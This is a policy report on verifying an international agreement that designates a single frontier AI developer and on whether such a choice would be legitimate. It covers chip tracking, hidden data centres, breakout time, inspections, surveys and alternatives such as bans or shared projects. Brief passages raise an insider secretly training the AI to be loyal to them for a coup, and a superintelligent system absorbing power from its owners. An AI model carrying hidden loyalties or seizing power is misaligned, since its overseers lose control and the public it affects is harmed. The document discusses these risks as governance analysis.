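Once an authority has chosen a developer, the other parties need evidence that nobody else is training a comparable system and that the chosen developer is keeping its promises, such as observing a speed limit. The promises are easier to check, since everyone knows where the developer works. Inspectors have to prove a negative to show that no rival project exists, and the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

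*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. Most of the eight proposals it reviews concentrate on monitored chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

As in the 1946 nuclear plan, authorising only one developer would simplify monitoring, because any other frontier training run would be a violation. But the developers not chosen would still run their existing models for customers in large data centres, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training.

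### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If they lost track of chips, the parties could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

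Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think inspectors could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

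The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal to delay superintelligence, would track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a project estimate quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The project's team had different intuitions about this and remains very uncertain.

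### Looking for hidden data centres

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how visible data centres of different sizes would be if nobody tried to hide them:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible equipment | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Mostly |
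| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The limit of about 10,000 comes from one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, of which the sample had only four. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

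Electricity records could help, because data centres draw a steady load day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and inspectors would need the records from utilities in the country they suspected. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

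A cheat could also spread its chips over many small sites and train over the internet. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI, a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, examines this loophole in an agreement it had proposed. The original version required registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and the revised version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. In simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secret training and forces the cheat to use five times as many sites, for a total of tens of thousands, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret, but its simulations extrapolate from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

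### Inspectors and chips that report on themselves

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly check these declarations on site. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* proposes a more intrusive method for AI, called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading labs, question staff, and have read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use. AI companies already log most of this for their own purposes.

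Such inspectors would probably notice if the chosen developer broke its speed limit, or if a losing lab started a large training run in a declared data centre. They couldn't detect a project at a site they didn't know about. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by letting inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no country has ever requested such an inspection.

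Chips could do some of the inspectors' work by reporting their location and what they are computing, or by shutting down unless the authority regularly renewed a licence. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared training run to check that the developer had described it honestly. But a government with physical possession of a chip might extract its secret key and fake its reports. Sceptics of a slowdown think it could take years to develop chips that resist such attacks, while the summary of Plan A allows one to two years for the verification technology. Human inspectors could start sooner.

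### Whistleblowers, spies and thieves

A secret project also needs people, and any of them might talk. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. A reward could persuade some of them to report violations. The US financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a government's project would also need protection, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies could also watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals.

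These methods will become less effective as AI does more of the research, because a project would then need fewer people. Research on algorithms is also hard to detect. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, which Scher considers effectively undetectable. But researchers need more chips to find out which ideas work at scale, and those larger experiments are easier to notice.

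A rival could avoid most of the training by stealing the chosen developer's model. In April testimony to a US commission, Lohn (2026) said that China's reasons for stealing AI technology were growing, partly because leading models had become useful in cyberattacks. Outsiders could not test one of them, Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Chip counts and satellite images wouldn't reveal such a theft. The chosen developer's security therefore matters as much as the search for hidden data centres.

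### Breakout time

Detection is useful only if the other parties can find a secret project and respond to it within the breakout time, which is the time the cheat needs to reach the forbidden capability. If the breakout time is 12 months and a response takes 2 months, they have 10 months to find the project.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at full speed while the leader stays paused, it catches up in 12 months. This takes longer than the six-month lag because, in the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to absorb as it gets closer.

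During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. A follower that cheats later therefore catches up faster. Suppose that a response takes two months, and that monitors have the same chance of finding a secret project each month and would take 12 months on average. With Gan's breakout times, the chance of finding it in time changes as follows:

| Months since the pause began | Breakout time | Time left for detection | Chance of detection in time |
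|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 10.0 months | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 8.3 months | 50% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 6.6 months | 42% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.1 months | 35% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 3.7 months | 27% |

In the main compliance example, a loser obeys only if it has at least a 50% chance of being caught, so these monitors would deter it for about six months. To deter it after two years, they would have to find a secret project in 5.4 months on average instead of 12.

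### How long an agreement can last

Gan adds that both countries have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. In the paper's main example, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the cheat's rival finds out in time, it rejoins the race, so a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. But as the breakout time shrinks, maintaining that 32% chance costs more. When the breakout time falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. The last month in which an agreement is still worthwhile depends on the assumptions:

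| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| A response takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. They also depend on how dangerous the race is. If it carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than rejoin the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after some safety research has made a race less deadly. Even where a 32% chance of being caught deters most cheating, a country that cheats anyway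 succeeds 68% of the time.

The model is pessimistic in assuming that the cheat secretly uses its country's entire AI programme. Suppose China had 15% of the world's AI compute and hid 1.4% of the world's total, the top of the range for Plan A. The hidden project would have about a tenth of China's compute. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so the project's research would run at about 30% of full speed. In the simplest version of Gan's formula, the breakout time would increase from 12 months to about 20. If inspectors also kept new chips away from the site, growing compute would no longer shorten the breakout time.

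Unlike the paused leader, a chosen developer would keep advancing, but it might do so very slowly. If it followed Gan's common rule and devoted only 0.06% of its compute to capability research, a foreign rival working at full speed would overtake it after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until it finished, the developer would have to devote at least 0.85%. The slowest and safest pace is therefore an option only if the other parties can detect and stop a rival within about a year.

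Better algorithms also shorten the breakout time by reducing the number of chips a project needs. If they halved this number every year, a system that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 12,500 in three years, close to the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Algorithms can spread to a secret project, so Plan A restricts them more than chips. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that this creates "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that countries could quickly turn to capability research if the deal collapsed.

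### What rivals have now

China's shortage of chips currently gives other countries more time. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Comparing single sites may exaggerate the gap, since a developer could train across several.

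Some chips escape official controls. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, though he said Nvidia had complied with export controls (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from an analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents that China's military is acquiring advanced American chips. Smuggled chips would be especially useful to a secret project because they are already missing from official records.

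Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's stronger models, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

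In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's advances spread to the follower lengthens the breakout time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months. The chosen developer could make distillation harder by restricting access to its models, but access may be what the losers want most in return for stopping. An authority that gave them access as compensation would also help any loser that intended to cheat.

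### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors with enough access to detect cheating may also learn secrets worth stealing. This conflict helped defeat efforts to establish international control of nuclear technology in 1946. A chosen developer would have particular reason to worry, since many of its inspectors would come from countries that had just given up competing with it. Secrets they took home could shorten those countries' breakout times.

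Supporters of whole-lab inspection reply that labs have few secrets left to protect. Employees move between labs and publish their research, and *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* argues that states could steal most of the rest. That may be true of today's companies, but a developer with a monopoly on transformative AI would probably have much better security. A reader commenting on the article objects that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage, and that inspectors would never see classified projects. The reply is that refusing to admit inspectors would itself justify sabotage. But armies have ordinary reasons to keep sites closed, so sabotaging sites that refuse inspection could start a conflict over a base with no AI project.

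An AI system could review the developer's code and tell inspectors only whether it broke the rules. Scher warns that inspectors would need to know that the reviewing AI saw all the code and that nobody had manipulated it. When inspectors interview a researcher, an official from the researcher's country could sit in. These precautions limit what leaks, but they make inspections slower and easier to obstruct. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so a country that also counted the loss of secrets might leave the agreement sooner.

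### How the agreement would end

A country that sees no lawful way out of an agreement may be more likely to break it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a limit on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO. The paper reviews treaties on weapons and the environment and finds none with specific criteria for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends three rules:

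- The agreement lasts five years, while a new organisation proposes conditions for safely relaxing the limit. These must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
- The parties have to approve the conditions. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A party can withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

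The notice period for withdrawing from the agreement is based on how fast an outsider could catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outside country started building one. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because such rights cause disputes. For example, North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

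In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. To keep it going for five years, the parties would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips. A fixed end date also gives developers a reason to stockpile chips and ideas to use after that date, as Finke acknowledges.

Finke also discusses an alternative condition, under which the limit would end when the parties set up a global AI project. Everyone would stop first, and only the joint project would resume, so rivals would have less opportunity to race for the right to develop during the talks. But if a particular country had to join, it could prolong the pause for everyone by refusing.

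## Would people accept a single chosen developer?

Inspections and penalties can restrain rival developers, but a chosen developer would also need acceptance from billions of other people. Surveys suggest that Americans would rather entrust advanced AI to a partnership than to a company or their own government alone, and many trust none of the three. The main objection to a single developer is that it concentrates power. Critics would prefer several regulated developers, one project under shared control, or no developer for now.

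### The right to decide

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. A government could have one kind of legitimacy without the other. It might win support for its chosen developer by lying about the risks, or choose fairly and still face mass protests.

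Acceptance also has practical value. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) warns that people may resist even technically sound oversight if they distrust the institution in charge. A ban on rival projects relies partly on whistleblowers, and researchers who thought the choice of developer was rigged would have less reason to report a secret project.

The right to decide usually rests on consent, a fair procedure or good results. Each procedure for choosing a developer does better on some of these than on others:

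| Procedure | Consent | Fair procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation by a few rich states | Only from their own citizens, through their governments | Outsiders get no hearing | Possible, if the states pick a careful developer |
| Vote weighted by money | From members that can afford a stake | Open rules, unequal voices | Depend on the largest shareholders |
| Draw among qualified candidates | From the candidates | Equal or agreed chances for candidates | Depend on the entry test |
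| Auction | From the bidders | Open rules that favour the rich | Money for compensation, but perhaps a reckless winner |

The nine founding countries of Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought concedes that the group is "unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions. This argument from results may be correct, but the other 91% would still have no reason to think they had been consulted.

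Countries sometimes put up with votes weighted by money. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which require 85%. Poorer members have objected for decades but stay because they may need a loan. They would probably stop accepting the arrangement if they no longer benefited from it.

A draw can be fair to the candidate developers, but none of them represents most people. Someone in Kenya gains little from OpenAI and Google having equal chances. In an auction, the seller may not own what it sells. A government can sell the use of radio frequencies over its own territory, but people abroad never authorised it to sell the right to put their lives at risk.

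A fair procedure may still persuade some of the losers to accept the choice. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 about the police and the courts, and found that their views of these authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got what they wanted. But few of these residents had as much at stake as a country that fears domination.

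### Concentrated power and shared mistakes

In its 2024 note on a single Western project, Forethought describes several ways that merging the developers would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any of today's companies. It would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the US government, so the two centres of power could merge.

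The most serious concern in the note is a coup. Someone inside the project could secretly train its AI to be loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover the secret loyalty. A small group with sole access to the most advanced systems might then take permanent control of the country.

A single developer's mistakes would also affect everyone at once. Suppose five developers each serve a fifth of the world, and each has an independent 10% chance of building a seriously flawed system. The chance that all five systems are flawed is 0.001%, while a single developer would have a 10% chance of exposing the whole world to a flaw. But the chance that at least one of the five is flawed is 41%. Five developers are much safer if people can switch away from a bad system, and one is safer if a single bad system could kill everyone. Both differences would be smaller in practice, because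 developers copy each other's methods and therefore each other's mistakes.

Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, which deliberately presents only the case against a single project, accepts that many developers may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Several projects are also only as secure as the weakest one, since a thief needs to steal from only one.

### Several developers, open to the world's investors

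In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to companies and letting people anywhere in the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom describes this as close to the status quo and offers it tentatively, as an option to compare with others.

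The plan relies on property law, which is better tested than any new AI institution. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, so they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Rival states could invest in the leading company instead of sabotaging it. The plan could start immediately, whereas a new international organisation might take years or decades to set up.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, governments could help it get ahead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors' access to chips, and waiving antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. That company would be close to a designated developer, although governments would weaken its rivals instead of banning their work.

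Bostrom argues that even this would be fairer than a US government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. His comparison uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for the world's stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

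The difference is small, and the poorest half of the world would own almost nothing either way. Votes could also be more concentrated than shares. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares, which could go to founders, carry 1,000. If one share in a thousand were special, the owners of those shares would have about half of the votes. Bostrom calls these numbers illustrative and wants both profits and votes to be widely spread. Governments, charities and pension funds could also hold shares for people too poor to buy their own.

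Forethought's 2024 note favours several projects for a different reason. Its best guess, though a very uncertain one, is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The note suggests that regulation could limit racing among Western companies, and that competition can improve safety when companies scrutinise each other's systems or customers demand safer ones. It also predicts that China would respond to a merged Western project by speeding up.

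Neither plan ends the international race. Bostrom expects that under present conditions a country like China would keep its own project even if it owned shares in American companies, because the United States might restrict exports of the best systems. Such investment might still make the Chinese project less urgent.

### One project under shared control

Forethought's 2026 proposal instead tentatively favors a single international project, because a developer with a monopoly could pause at dangerous moments. It also identifies concentrated power as a danger, but argues that a coalition of democracies could control that power through divided votes, kill switches, encrypted model weights and shared equity.

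Part of the argument is that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, and a majority of a group of them is much less likely to want this than a single leader is. If each of the nine founding leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to seize power, the chance that at least five did would be less than 0.1%. But the United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, so on those questions the risk would still be 10%. The coalition mainly protects against this risk in decisions that need broader agreement, such as which values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights.

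Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes that if the first project to build AGI might effectively become a world government, its founders should make the arrangement explicitly temporary, with a time limit, and leave the permanent one for later. A mistake in the original choice would then be easier to correct, provided the project gave up power when its time was up.

The 2024 note asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. Companies have to respond to competitors to survive, but a monopoly follows its rules only as long as its leaders keep that policy. Kill switches and divided weights are a partial answer because they don't depend on the host's goodwill, but they have to work before the host can get around them.

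### No developer for now

Others think nobody should develop transformative AI yet. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people can't control a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He expects such a system to absorb power instead of giving it to its owner, so choosing the right owner wouldn't help.

Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Governments keep accounts of the computing power that developers use to train and run AI.
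- They set hard caps on both uses, partly through security features built into chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties are strictly liable for harm, while safer designs get legal protection.
- The most dangerous systems need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone develops them.

Under Aguirre's plan, companies could still build "Tool AI", which might be extremely capable but would lack at least one of the three properties. Some of these tools could be transformative without being AGI, so the plan wouldn't remove every reason to race, and governments would still have to decide who could build the most powerful tools.

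MIRI proposes an international agreement that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until there is a broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The second condition requires public consent, but the statement doesn't define how much support would be enough or in which countries.

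Under a ban, governments would not have to choose a developer yet, but someone would still have to decide when to lift it. Inspectors enforcing the ban would also need extensive powers over data centres and research, which a government could abuse.

### What each answer assumes

| Answer | Difficulty of making AI safe | Honesty of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Companies can manage it while competing, and one failure isn't fatal | The host regulates well and doesn't seize the companies |
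| One project under shared control | One careful developer can manage it with enough time | Members use the time to pause, and the host respects their rights |
| No developer for now | Nobody can manage it yet | States keep the ban for years and don't abuse inspections |

People who disagree about the right answer often disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, a coup is a bigger danger than an uncontrollable machine, and having several developers provides some protection against a coup. If even a patient developer would fail, shared control would give more countries a say in choosing the developer but would not make the AI safe.

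Distrust of governments counts against all three answers, but not equally. A dishonest government could do great harm by abusing inspections, and far more by taking over the only superintelligence. People who trust neither governments nor the technology therefore have some reason to prefer a ban, if they think it would hold.

### What surveys show

No major survey appears to have covered who should be the sole developer of transformative AI, but several have covered related questions. Sargent and colleagues at RAND asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. It was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports what people chose when they had to give something up, and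 Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* covers disputes between companies and the government.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" came first, followed by multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | Top three: international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth |
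| Fathom | Americans, spring 2026 | International coordination on AGI, or full US control? | 49% to 41% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |

These results don't support handing the decision to a single company. They give slightly more support to an international project, and Gallup also found majorities in favour of multilateral cooperation in developing AI. But many people have no settled view, and their answers change when a question includes a drawback. In Fathom's survey, 83% supported slowing AGI until people understand the risks better. Respondents split almost evenly when the slowdown required international coordination, and support fell further when that coordination meant giving up some American control.

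Trust in companies also depends on the question asked. Fathom found that 61% of Americans trusted technology companies on AI, compared with 71% for independent experts, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. But in Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. People may trust a company's competence without wanting it to make those decisions.

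The institutions that people trust most are often the least able to develop transformative AI. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in which university researchers were the most trusted, at 50%, followed by the US military at 49%. No university can now afford to compete with the leading companies.

Americans have clearer views about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority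 support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Public opinion about who should decide AI's future may not be firm. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned by a new group led by the AI safety campaigner Alex Bores. Both Democrats and Republicans wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide. But the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so a well-funded campaign for or against a chosen developer could change many minds.

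Foreign opinion is a bigger obstacle for an American developer. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 25 countries and found that a median of 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. Many people also know little about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. The Indian and Kenyan governments could consent to a single developer on their citizens' behalf, but few of those citizens would know what their government had agreed to.

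### What citizens' assemblies can add

A citizens' assembly gives a randomly chosen group time to study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. This avoids one weakness of polls, which often record opinions that people form on the spot.

The assemblies on AI so far have been small or narrow. In 2023 the British group Connected by Data had 11 members of the public follow events around the UK's AI Safety Summit. Their recommendations included a global governing body in which citizens would sit alongside governments and companies. The same year, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. These projects suggest that ordinary people can form considered views on AI, but neither group was asked to choose a developer or could compel anyone to follow its advice.

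Voters may also reject an assembly's recommendation. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. In the referendum that followed, 58% of voters supported it, just short of the required 60%.

An assembly would be better suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept than to comparing companies' safety records. Its members could set the pass mark before the tests, and evaluators could then apply it. An international assembly would also give people in countries without a candidate developer some influence over the choice.

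### Suing the companies or taking them over

Some opponents of the race have gone to court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups are suing under the state's law against unfair competition. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their computers and other property. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

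Under that law, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in another case in 2023. The nonprofits still have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry.

If plaintiffs won a suit against the five companies, the court could stop those companies but not Chinese developers. A designated developer would be even more exposed to such a suit, because a single court order could halt all lawful work at the frontier. Congress could protect the developer from state law, but removing people's right to sue would give them another reason to consider the choice illegitimate.

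Other critics want the public to own the companies. Schneier and Sanders point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that both companies' founders promised to be more trustworthy than the existing giants, and argue that market incentives then changed them too. Schneier and Sanders want AI to serve democratic values instead of corporate profits, and cite America's record of supporting space and telecommunications technology for the public good.

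Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of AI companies. Euronews notes that Altman and Trump also favour a public stake but disagree about its size. Verasight told half of its respondents that Sanders had proposed the idea and the other half only that "a Senator" had. Most people in both groups supported it, 64% of those given his name and 69% of the others.

Public ownership gives citizens a claim on the profits, but whoever runs the government would control the technology. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so many supporters of public ownership might object to him having that control. Private control also worries experts. The think tank CFR surveyed 350 experts, and 75% expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments. If the US nationalised the developer, foreigners would get no share of the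 profits or control.

### What outsiders could get besides money

Money may be the easiest thing to offer countries outside the choosing group, but it wouldn't protect them from domination. Bostrom adds that many people and states care about their standing relative to others, a concern that no amount of shared wealth can satisfy.

Forethought's 2026 proposal would divide half of its 10% equity reserve equally among the countries that stop frontier training, and the other half according to population. The United States would still hold more than 100 times as much equity per person as countries outside the founding group would get from the reserve, although it would have to pay for its stake. The proposal also offers these countries cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

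The sovereignty promise addresses what outsiders probably fear most, but it may be the hardest to trust. When Ukraine gave up its Soviet missiles, it received written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. A promise about AI would be more credible if outsiders could check it, for instance by having their own experts test whether the system secretly favours its host.

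Some countries could also host part of the project. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word. This would protect only the host countries, and most countries would never get a frontier data centre.

Other offers would require little of the chosen developer. It could warn every country of dangerous incidents, let their representatives question it in public, and promise them seats when the temporary arrangement ends. These offers would give a small country information and a hearing, which a share of the profits wouldn't, though none would let it stop the project.

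Outsiders will get better terms if they bargain before the developer is chosen, while the choosing states still need them to refrain from stealing the model, supplying chips to a rival or hosting a secret project. A poor country with no chips, spies or AI researchers has little to bargain with, and would have to join with other countries or rely on the choosing states' sense of justice.
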